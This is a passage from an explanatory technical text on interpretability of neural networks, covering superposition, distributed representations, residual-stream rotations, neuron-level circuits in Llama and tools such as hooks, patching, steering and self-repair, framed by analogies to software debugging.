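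Collisions may also be more common on the inputs that people most want to debug. Elhage and colleagues found that their network tended to put features that often occur together at right angles, while features that never occur together shared a dimension. This sharing causes errors on inputs with unusual combinations of features, and people often discover faults on unusual inputs. An attacker can also exploit the overlaps by making small changes to the input whose effects add up. The toy network's vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

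### Changing one feature changes the others

When the programmer debugging `average` set `sum` to 18, the other variables kept their values. In superposition, adding an amount a along the direction of feature i changes the reading of every feature j by a(wᵢ · wⱼ). In the pentagon, adding 1 along the direction of feature 1 raises the readings of features 2 and 5 by 0.31 and lowers those of 3 and 4 by 0.81. No direction changes only one reading, because h contains only two numbers, so any two readings determine the other three.

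Removing a feature has the same problem. Suppose only feature 2 is on, and a researcher wants to check that feature 1 plays no part in the output. They remove the component of h along feature 1's direction by subtracting 0.31 times w₁. The reading for feature 1 falls to 0, but the reading for feature 3, which is also off, rises from 0.31 to 0.56 and passes the threshold. If the output changes, the researcher may conclude that feature 1 was involved even though it was off.

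In a space with thousands of dimensions, each overlap is much smaller, but a large change can still disturb many features slightly. Researchers also have to estimate each feature's direction. To steer a language model, they often compare its activations on two contrasting sets of texts and add the difference to later activations. The estimated direction may include other properties that happened to accompany the intended one in those texts, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. Changing activations along that direction would then have side effects even if the features' true directions were at right angles.

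The overlaps also make weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, the matrix WᵀW connects feature 1 to feature 2 with a weight of 0.31, although the task never requires one to affect the other. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model more broadly.

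### Shared storage in ordinary software

Programs also pack several values into a small space, but with an exact rule for decoding them. In C, a programmer can declare bit fields, variables that occupy only part of a byte. Two four-bit fields can share a byte without exceeding its capacity, and each can hold any number from 0 to 15. If they hold 9 and 6, the byte is 9 × 16 + 6 = 150. Dividing 150 by 16 gives 9 with a remainder of 6, and every other byte also decodes to exactly one pair of numbers. The compiler records where each field starts and how long it is, so a debugger can print or change one field without touching the other.

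Compressed memory is a closer match, because it depends on regularities in the data, as superposition depends on sparsity. Some operating systems compress memory that programs have not used recently, then restore an exact copy when a program needs it. If the data has few regularities, the compressed copy takes up more space. A network layer has a fixed width, so having too many features active at once causes errors in the values instead.

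Exact decoding is sometimes possible in superposition as well. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, have shown that if at most k of the n features are on, about k log(n/k) dimensions can be enough to recover every strength exactly. According to Shi and colleagues, the directions must be suitably spread out, and the decoder must search for the sparsest explanation of h instead of taking dot products. A single linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as fast as k², and recovers the strengths only approximately.

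Someone inspecting a trained network has no record of the feature directions. Researchers try to estimate them, for instance with sparse autoencoders, but the estimated directions may not be the ones the network uses, even if they reconstruct the activations well. Another risk is that a search algorithm might recover a value from h that the next layer cannot, since that layer applies only a matrix and a simple nonlinear function.

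### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity. Polysemanticity concerns what a single neuron responds to, whereas superposition concerns the directions of features in the layer as a whole. Superposition can occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the feature directions are all at right angles but don't line up with the neurons.

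Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), identified another cause of polysemantic neurons, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Because the initial weights are random, each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the rest. If the loss includes a penalty that favours sparse activations, training strengthens that connection and weakens the others until the feature depends on that neuron alone. Two features can, by chance, begin with their strongest connections to the same neuron. If their weights there have opposite signs and the two features never occur together, sharing the neuron does not increase the loss, so training leaves both features on it.

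The chance that two given features start on the same one of m neurons is 1/m, and half the time their signs are opposite. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/4m.

For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that number is about four, even though there are sixteen neurons for every feature. Widening the layer reduces the number slowly, and the layer would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring it below one.

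Noise during training can also make neurons polysemantic. A shortage of neurons does not always make mixing necessary. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a simple task on which changing the starting biases gave more neurons a single meaning without raising the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is therefore not enough to show that the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

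### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues found that a network can compute on features while they share neurons. If it had to separate them first, a debugger would have a cleaner place to look. The researchers trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method takes two neurons per feature, but their network had only 40 neurons for 100 features. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were always on, but many features when they were very sparse. Even in the sparse case, the network computed a useful approximation.

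At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron's highest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while its moderate activations come from several. Labels based on the excerpts that activate a neuron most, like those OpenAI and Transluce produced, would therefore make it seem more specific to one feature than it is.

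Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that computes "A and B" for every pair of yes-or-no features. As Shi and colleagues explain, each neuron adds up a random selection of features and subtracts 1, so it is positive only when at least two features in its selection are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether both are on. No neuron stands for "A and B", so setting a breakpoint on that condition would require knowing the wiring and combining many values. The proof applies to extremely wide layers, since its formula for the width includes a factor that is about 25 billion for a million features.

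Whether training finds such solutions seems to depend on the loss. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it beat a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task had accidentally mixed the features somewhat, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. All the features shared neurons when the loss was instead the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

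Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random, untrained layers let a probe recover "A and B" for every pair of features A and B. This is another reason not to rely on a successful probe alone.

### Evidence from language models

Superposition is much harder to demonstrate in a language model than in a toy network, where researchers know the features because they generate the data. Elhage and colleagues argued that their toy results fit what people had observed in large networks. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. But they also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

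The most direct measurements concern a language model's output matrix, which produces the token scores. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each token as a feature and its row of the matrix as the feature's direction. Vocabularies have more than fifty thousand tokens, but each row has at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the width m grew, much as it would for random directions.

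Liu and colleagues connect this to the well-known finding that larger models have predictably lower losses. In a version of the toy network where all the features shared the space, the loss was proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, because most of it came from squared overlaps. They then fitted the losses of the real models with

L = C/m^α + constant,

where the constant covers the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

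This agreement is suggestive, but wider models are normally also deeper, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues add that the study did not measure the middle layers or establish why the loss falls. The evidence is also strongest for the output matrix, where a debugger needs it least because the matrix is one of the few parts of a language model with designed meanings.

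Two papers from 2026 question how much the usual evidence for superposition shows. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* argues that some neurons that seem to respond to several concepts may be responding to one word with several senses, and that common measures of superposition do not distinguish the two cases. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* observes that the classic analysis covers a single narrow layer, whereas a language model has many successive layers.

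Researchers also need to settle what counts as one feature before they can show that a middle layer has more features than dimensions. Finding many readable directions is not enough, because even two numbers can be combined into an unlimited number of different weighted sums, most of which would not be separate features. Some features may not be single directions either. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a quantity varies along a curve, or a concept takes up several dimensions.

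## Distributed representations and the choice of coordinates

Even a layer with enough dimensions for all its features may have no neuron for a particular concept, because the network can spread the concept over many neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a local representation, which uses one unit for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

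Hinton and colleagues accept that a local representation is easier to understand, because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of its knowledge. The drawback is that when such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, only the connections of the chimpanzee unit change. In a distributed network, the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share many active units. This overlap makes the units hard to label, but it also helps the network to generalise. When it learns this fact about chimpanzees, the stronger connections from the shared units also make it more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions, which is often a good guess.

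Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which develops his 1986 work, makes the idea a hypothesis about human intuition. He proposes that the concepts people consciously use correspond to complex patterns over many units, and that each unit belongs to many such patterns. In his example, a model that converts verbs to the past tense represents "go" as a large pattern over fine details of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Each unit in the pattern has a meaning, but a much narrower one than the word's. Smolensky also holds that descriptions at the level of concepts will generally be incomplete, informal or approximate. If that is true of language models, even correct labels for their concepts would describe the computation only roughly.

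### Composition and superposition

People use "distributed" for arrangements that have very different consequences for inspection. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) separates composition from superposition using an example that Thorpe devised for neuroscience. In the example, a network uses binary neurons to represent objects that each have one of four colours and one of four shapes.

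| Code | Neurons needed | What represents a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for "green square" |
| Compositional | 8 | One neuron for "green" and one for "square" |
| Dense | 4 | A pattern over all four neurons |

The compositional code represents each object with two neurons, but each neuron has a single meaning, so a reader can understand all sixteen objects from eight short descriptions. In the dense code, which Olah describes as maximal superposition, no neuron has a meaning that a reader could state without describing the others. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of the four usually cannot pick out all the green objects.

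The two strategies draw on the same limited set of joint neuron states, so using more of one leaves less room for the other. Eight on-off neurons have 2⁸ = 256 joint states. They can represent eight features that occur in any combination, or up to 256 things that never occur together, but not 256 features that combine freely. A code can mix the strategies if only a few features are on at a time. In Thorpe's mixed code, green turns on neurons A and B, and square turns on D and E, while other colours and shapes reuse the same neurons.

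Olah mentions a further sense of "distributed", in which the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. He sets it aside as trivial because a rotation would line them up. His example is word vectors, which might have separate directions for singular or plural, male or female, and large or small. These features don't interfere with one another, and each can be recovered exactly. But if someone halts the network without knowing the rotation, every coordinate they print will be a mixture of features.

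### Two objects at once

A compositional code does not record which features belong to the same object. If the network has to represent a red circle and a blue square at once, the neurons for red, blue, circle and square are all on. A red square and a blue circle would turn on the same four. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem, and point out that conventional programs solve it easily. A program creates two records in memory, each holding one object's colour and shape.

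A network could instead have a neuron for every combination, as in the local code, but the number of neurons grows quickly. It could also add the same tag to the activations for "red" and "circle", and a different one to those for "blue" and "square". *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses such tags, called ID vectors, which may encode information by reference instead of by value. The tag is like a pointer in C, whose numerical value doesn't describe the data at that address. The variable's type identifies it as a pointer, so a debugger can follow it. A researcher who finds the direction of an ID vector might search indefinitely for a property of the input that it stands for.

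### Why a variable has no address

In a distributed representation, the strength v of a feature with direction w is a dot product:

v = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ.

In the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, this sum has 4,096 terms. No single entry of h holds v, so v has no address to read or set a watchpoint on.

A debugger could handle a variable spread over thousands of numbers if it had a record of w. Debug information can already give a variable's location as a formula, such as the one that recovers a discarded loop index from a pointer. If a compiler had recorded w, a debugger could print v by computing the sum. Assuming that w has length 1, it could change v to a new value v′ by adding (v′ − v)w to h, which would leave the strengths of features at right angles to w unchanged. However, training produces no record of w.

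Knowledge that the network is not currently using is even harder to locate. A program's constants stay in memory even when the program isn't reading them, but in the networks that Hinton and colleagues describe, an inactive pattern doesn't exist anywhere. The network can recreate the pattern from its connection strengths, but each connection helps to recreate many patterns, so no single place holds any one of them.

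### Rotating the residual stream

The architecture gives no reason to prefer the residual stream's own coordinates as a starting point for analysis. For example, a residual stream of only two numbers might have the value (3, 1), where 3 is the strength of "plural subject" and 1 the strength of "past tense". A later part of the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a vector for that feature. If the residual stream and both of these vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the dot products stay the same, but each coordinate of the residual stream now mixes the two features.

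| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Reader for "plural subject" | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| What it reads | 3 | 3 |
| Reader for "past tense" | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| What it reads | 1 | 1 |

Every coordinate of the stream has changed, but the rest of the network receives the same values. Before the turn, printing the first coordinate would have shown the strength of "plural subject". Afterwards, it would show a blend of both features.

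The same change is possible in a full transformer. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Each matrix that writes to the residual stream becomes R·W_write. These are the matrix of starting vectors and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Since

R(r + a + m) = Rr + Ra + Rm,

the whole stream rotates, at every layer. Each matrix that reads from the stream, including the one that produces the token scores, becomes W_read·Rᵀ. What it reads is then

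(W_read Rᵀ)(Rr) = W_read r,

exactly as before. The attention weights, the neurons and the network's output are all unchanged.

Before a block reads the stream, Llama normalises the vector by dividing it by √(ε + average of rᵢ²), where ε is a tiny constant. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the divisor stays the same. Llama then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which would break the rotational symmetry, but a matrix always comes next, so one can multiply these factors into that matrix and replace them with 1 before rotating. Some older transformers also subtract the average of the coordinates, and one can build that step into the matrices that write to the stream.

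A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 independent angles. Every trained Llama model therefore belongs to a vast, continuous family of models that give the same outputs, and in most of them the 2,017th number of the stream is a different mixture. Training may still favour some coordinates, since common optimisers set the step size separately for each weight. But a researcher can't assume that a coordinate means something just because it has a number. This may partly explain why random directions in BERT's sentence vectors looked as meaningful as single coordinates.

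Rotations preserve the angles between features, but researchers also disagree about how to measure those angles. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch. They argue that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, should be at right angles under a corrected dot product,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C records how the coordinates of the model's output vectors vary together. Two features that seem to overlap might be perpendicular by this measure. Bau suspects that the proofs have gaps in their assumptions. The correction also cannot explain superposition away, because the limit of m perpendicular directions in m dimensions still applies.

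### Why MLP neurons are different

The argument fails inside an MLP block because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (2.83, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because both numbers are positive. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0), so the network would compute something different.

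*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual term for such coordinates, a privileged basis. The architecture applies an operation that would change if the coordinates were rotated, and this encourages features to align with them.

Two kinds of change to a layer can still leave the network's output the same. The first is reordering the neurons, provided that their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A neuron's number is therefore as arbitrary as a variable's address. The second is rescaling a neuron. With a ReLU, doubling the neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't affect later layers.

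In Llama, the rescaling can even reverse a neuron's sign. Each neuron there is a product of two parts,

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the normalised residual stream, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Multiplying u and the outgoing weights by −1 changes every value h takes to −h, but leaves the block's output the same. A reading of 7.2 therefore means nothing without the outgoing weights, and neither does its sign.

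These freedoms are much more limited than those of the residual stream, because reordering and rescaling never mix two neurons together. A feature that has its own neuron in one of these equivalent networks therefore has one in all of them. Even with a privileged basis, though, a feature may not have its own neuron, as polysemantic neurons show.

### Features on circles and curves

Rotating to the right coordinates helps only if each feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, each day is a point in a plane, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees from the next.

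| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The circle works well for calendar questions. To find the day four days after Friday, a network can rotate the point four steps to Tuesday, without a special rule for the end of the week. But neither coordinate is a variable by itself. A first coordinate of 0.62 could mean Tuesday or Sunday. Tripling Monday's coordinates gives (3, 0), which is in Monday's direction but outside the circle. Replacing the point with the average of all seven days gives (0, 0), which doesn't represent any day.

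Quantities that don't cycle can also follow a curve. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a model represents position in a line of text this way. Suppose three neurons respond to the start, middle and end of a line, with some overlap. As the position advances, their values move from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). A researcher who averages the two ends to set the position to the middle will get (0.5, 0, 0.5), which no position produces.

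Hinton and colleagues analysed a related scheme called coarse coding, in which each unit is on whenever a point falls inside a large circular zone. The zones overlap, so a point's position is given by the set of units that are on. For a feature with k continuous properties, the accuracy grows as

accuracy ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹,

where n is the number of units and r the radius of the zones. With six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes vaguer. A unit with a hopelessly broad label may therefore belong to a very precise code. The method breaks down when too many points are present at once, because each zone then contains several.

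### Small circuits made of neurons

By the argument so far, MLP neurons should be easier to interpret than the dimensions of the residual stream, but superposition and distributed codes could still make them uninterpretable. Interpretability researchers widely assumed that they did. The main evidence against this assumption comes from Arora and colleagues, who looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

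Their test uses pairs of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". For each sentence, m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The researchers keep a chosen set of neurons C and ablate all the others, replacing each with its average value. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every neuron ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 for the chosen neurons alone, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after ablating only the chosen neurons. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the network could do the task without them.

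To choose the neurons, the researchers estimate how much each one contributes. Their preferred method, RelP, uses

contribution = Δv · ∂m/∂v,

where Δv is the difference in the neuron's value between the singular and plural versions. They calculate the gradient on a simplified copy of the model that treats the attention weights and parts of the other nonlinear operations as constants. The final test uses the original model, on 40 pairs of sentences that played no part in the choice.

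About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron at two different tokens is counted twice in the 200, so the true share is even smaller. Neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features with RelP, but needed somewhat larger circuits with Integrated Gradients, an older method of estimating contributions. Neurons also outperformed the outputs of the MLP blocks in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

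That comparison with MLP outputs is the most direct test of the argument about coordinates. An MLP block's output is a fixed linear function of its neurons, but it is expressed in the coordinates of the residual stream. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons have a privileged basis. A single active neuron adds to nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, so representing an effect that depends on one neuron can require thousands of output coordinates.

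The ablated neurons keep their average values, which still carry whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, and producing a verb at all may take many more. There are also many more connections than neurons. To get above 80% faithfulness while removing connections, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 of them among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons.

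### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The tracing method identified 257 neurons that contributed substantially. The researchers hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

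They then multiplied the values in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the labels suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not alter the top answer.

The six groups encouragingly match those that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with a different method. But the researchers who selected the neurons here already knew these categories, and their tidy diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. A test of a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, provides stronger evidence. Adjusting its value switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions of this kind that they tested.

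Anyone relying on the automatic labels would have missed what some of the neurons do. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is labeled "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The mismatch was clearer in a test on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In 99.9% of comparisons, one neuron in layer 21 contributed more to a sum ending in 1 than to a sum that did not. For sums ending in 7, the researchers found a neuron in layer 28 whose label describes years in passages about US presidents and historical timelines. That label may correctly describe text that activates the neuron, but someone debugging the model's arithmetic would skip the neuron.

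Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to group neurons and for better automatic descriptions. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many tokens, and so did not seem specific to the task.

Their results make a strong case that MLP neurons satisfy one of a debugger's five guarantees, a known location. "Neuron 8079 in layer 23, at the last token" refers to the same place in the network on every input, and the experiments show that reading and changing activations at such places can be useful. A concept's location is less certain, because researchers must trace it for each task and may find it in several layers. Retraining the model from different starting weights would also give its neurons new roles.

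Neurons are only partly separate as storage. A researcher can overwrite one neuron without directly changing any other in the same layer, but this changes every feature that uses it. The arithmetic neuron with a label about presidents shows that a location doesn't guarantee a single meaning. The method also doesn't supply an intended value, so the researchers relied on knowing the capital of Texas to judge that "Austin" was correct.

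## Breakpoints, stepping and setting values inside a network

Every neuron has a fixed place in the network, so a researcher can halt the computation there, read the neuron's value, change it and let the network continue. Most GDB commands have a similar counterpart in a transformer. These counterparts are easy to carry out, but knowing where to use them and how to interpret the results is harder.

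### Stopping with a hook

A hook is a function that runs each time a chosen part of a network finishes computing. It receives the activations that part just computed and can save them, pause execution, or return different ones. Here is a simplified hook in Python for the neurons in Llama's MLP blocks.

```
1  def hook(neurons, layer):
2      if layer == 23 and neurons[-1, 8079] > 5:
3          breakpoint()
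4      return neurons
```

The table `neurons` has a row for each token and a column for each neuron, and `-1` selects the last row. Line 3 opens Python's ordinary debugger, so the hook is a conditional breakpoint on neuron 8079 in layer 23, the "say a capital" neuron, with an invented threshold of 5. A researcher could change the neuron's value by adding a line such as `neurons[-1, 8079] = 0` before line 4.

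When a transformer processes a prompt, it computes each layer for all the tokens together, so a researcher can't halt it between the fifth and sixth tokens. The researcher can instead halt it after a layer and read the activations for the fifth token. When the transformer generates an answer, it runs through all its layers once for each new token, so a researcher can also halt it between tokens. The neurons within a layer have no set order, so only whole blocks, not the individual neurons inside them, are guaranteed a known place in the order of execution.

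### No line stands for a task

In a C program, a programmer can often choose a breakpoint by task. The function `average` runs only when something needs an average, so a breakpoint inside it never fires for anything else. A researcher can also stop a standard transformer after layer 12, but that point isn't specific to any task, because the model runs every layer in the same order on every input.

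Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. A small learned component in these models sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, so different tokens run through different weights. But training determines which tokens go to which experts, and nobody assigned an expert to a task.

Although every component runs, few of them matter to a given prediction. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a program from Meta that finds the ones that do. It runs the whole prompt first, then works backwards from the predicted token and keeps only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. The user can open any remaining block and see the neurons that contributed most, which are not always those with the highest values. In one example, a small model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732, and the tool shows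 an MLP block in layer 10 raising the scores of numbers above 32. This method is about 100 times faster than testing connections one by one with patching, and the researchers tried it on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

A network may have fairly few places worth setting a breakpoint. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts at each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The blogger inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in loss. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Someone debugging a larger model therefore has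 more neurons to inspect, even though they make up a smaller share of the total. The discarded neurons may also matter to a particular fault, even if removing them barely raises average loss.

### Stepping through shared arithmetic

GDB's `step` command runs the program to the next source line. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is to run the model to the next block. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks, so producing one token takes 64 steps.

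Each step is very large, however, and serves many computations at once. While the network processes "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a single MLP block could be adding information about Texas, grammar and the form of the answer. A computer also switches between many tasks, but it keeps a separate stack for each, and a debugger can follow one of them. In a transformer, all these computations use the same residual stream.

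A value that appears at one step may also disappear at the next. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it, but not against those of earlier layers. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, while random directions in Llama's residual stream typically overlap by about 1/64. The effect is absent before training and is strongest on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context.

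Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible interpretations and the next, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete everything except "million". They have not tested this explanation directly. If it is right, someone who halts the network between the two layers will see interpretations that the second will remove. Reordered statements in optimized software can mislead a debugger user in a similar way.

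### What takes the place of a call stack

When a program halts, its call stack shows which function called which. A transformer has no such record because its layers don't call one another. The residual stream does not record which block added what, or which later computations depend on each addition.

Some parts of a transformer resemble parts of a stack. The layers run in a fixed order, but layer 9 does not wait for layer 10 to return a result, whereas a function does wait for the function it calls. Token positions are more like stack frames, because neuron 8079 has a separate value at each position, just as the argument `a` has a separate value in each call to `foo`. But a position corresponds to a piece of text, not a task. It may also hold information about other text, since models seem to gather information about a passage at its closing punctuation.

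The closest thing to a lasting record is the store of attention keys and values. At every position, an attention head computes a key, which determines how much weight later positions give to that position, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The software keeps both in memory while the model generates text, to avoid computing them again. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 65,536 numbers per token. Unlike stack frames, these entries normally remain while the text is in use, and any later token can draw on them. The attention weights show which positions a head drew information from, but not what the information was for.

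To get something like a stack trace, researchers have to trace contributions backwards, as the Meta tool does. The resulting graph is an estimate, and its size depends on the threshold the user sets, whereas a debugger with complete debug information recovers the exact chain of calls.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Debugger users often change a value and let the program continue, as in the session where the programmer set `sum` to 18. Interpretability researchers do this to activations in several ways. In the formulas below, a(x) is an activation on the prompt x.

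| Method | New value | Equivalent for `sum` |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Set it to 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of a over many prompts | Set it to its usual value |
| Patching | a(x′), from another prompt x′ | Copy it from another run |
| Steering | a(x) + c·d, where d is a direction and c a strength | Add something to it |

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a notation from the theory of causation for such changes. With it, the effect of replacing a with a new value ã is

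effect = m(x | do(a = ã)) − m(x),

where m measures the output, for example by the score of the correct next token. The term do(a = ã) means that ã replaces whatever the network would have computed at that point, and that everything afterwards runs as usual.

To use patching, a researcher might run the question about Dallas and the same question about Chicago, then copy one layer's activations at "Chicago" into the Dallas run. If the answer changes from Austin to Springfield, those activations carry the information about the city that the answer depends on. When x′ is an unrelated prompt, patching mainly removes information, and researchers call it resample ablation.

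The website *Neuron Persona Library* documents steering on a very large scale. The experimenters took the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B one at a time, pushed each one up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" For a neuron with output weights w, they changed the residual stream h after the neuron's layer by

h ← h + c·w, with c = ±α · r/‖w‖,

where r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer and α is between 0.5 and 1.25. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it replied that it was a smallpox virus.

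In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering open models with directions taken from well-chosen neurons changed behaviour about as well as steering with directions trained for the purpose.

### When later layers compensate

If a programmer sets `sum` to 0, nothing later in `average` restores it. Language models, however, often partly restore what a researcher removes, which interpretability researchers call self-repair.

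McGrath and colleagues discovered how common this is by measuring each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much it adds to a token's final score without help from later layers. Its total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

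The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, and the 1,209 prompts asked for facts, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To ablate a block, the researchers replaced its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed much more to the correct answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a block that directly added 2.0 to the score would seem to add only 0.6.

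Earlier researchers suspected that networks develop backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards it for having them. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary training text. They define

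self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

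Part of the effect, possibly 30%, comes from the last normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows. If the removed head was in the last layer, the change in the score is

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect.

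Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a change of only 2% in the stream's length offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

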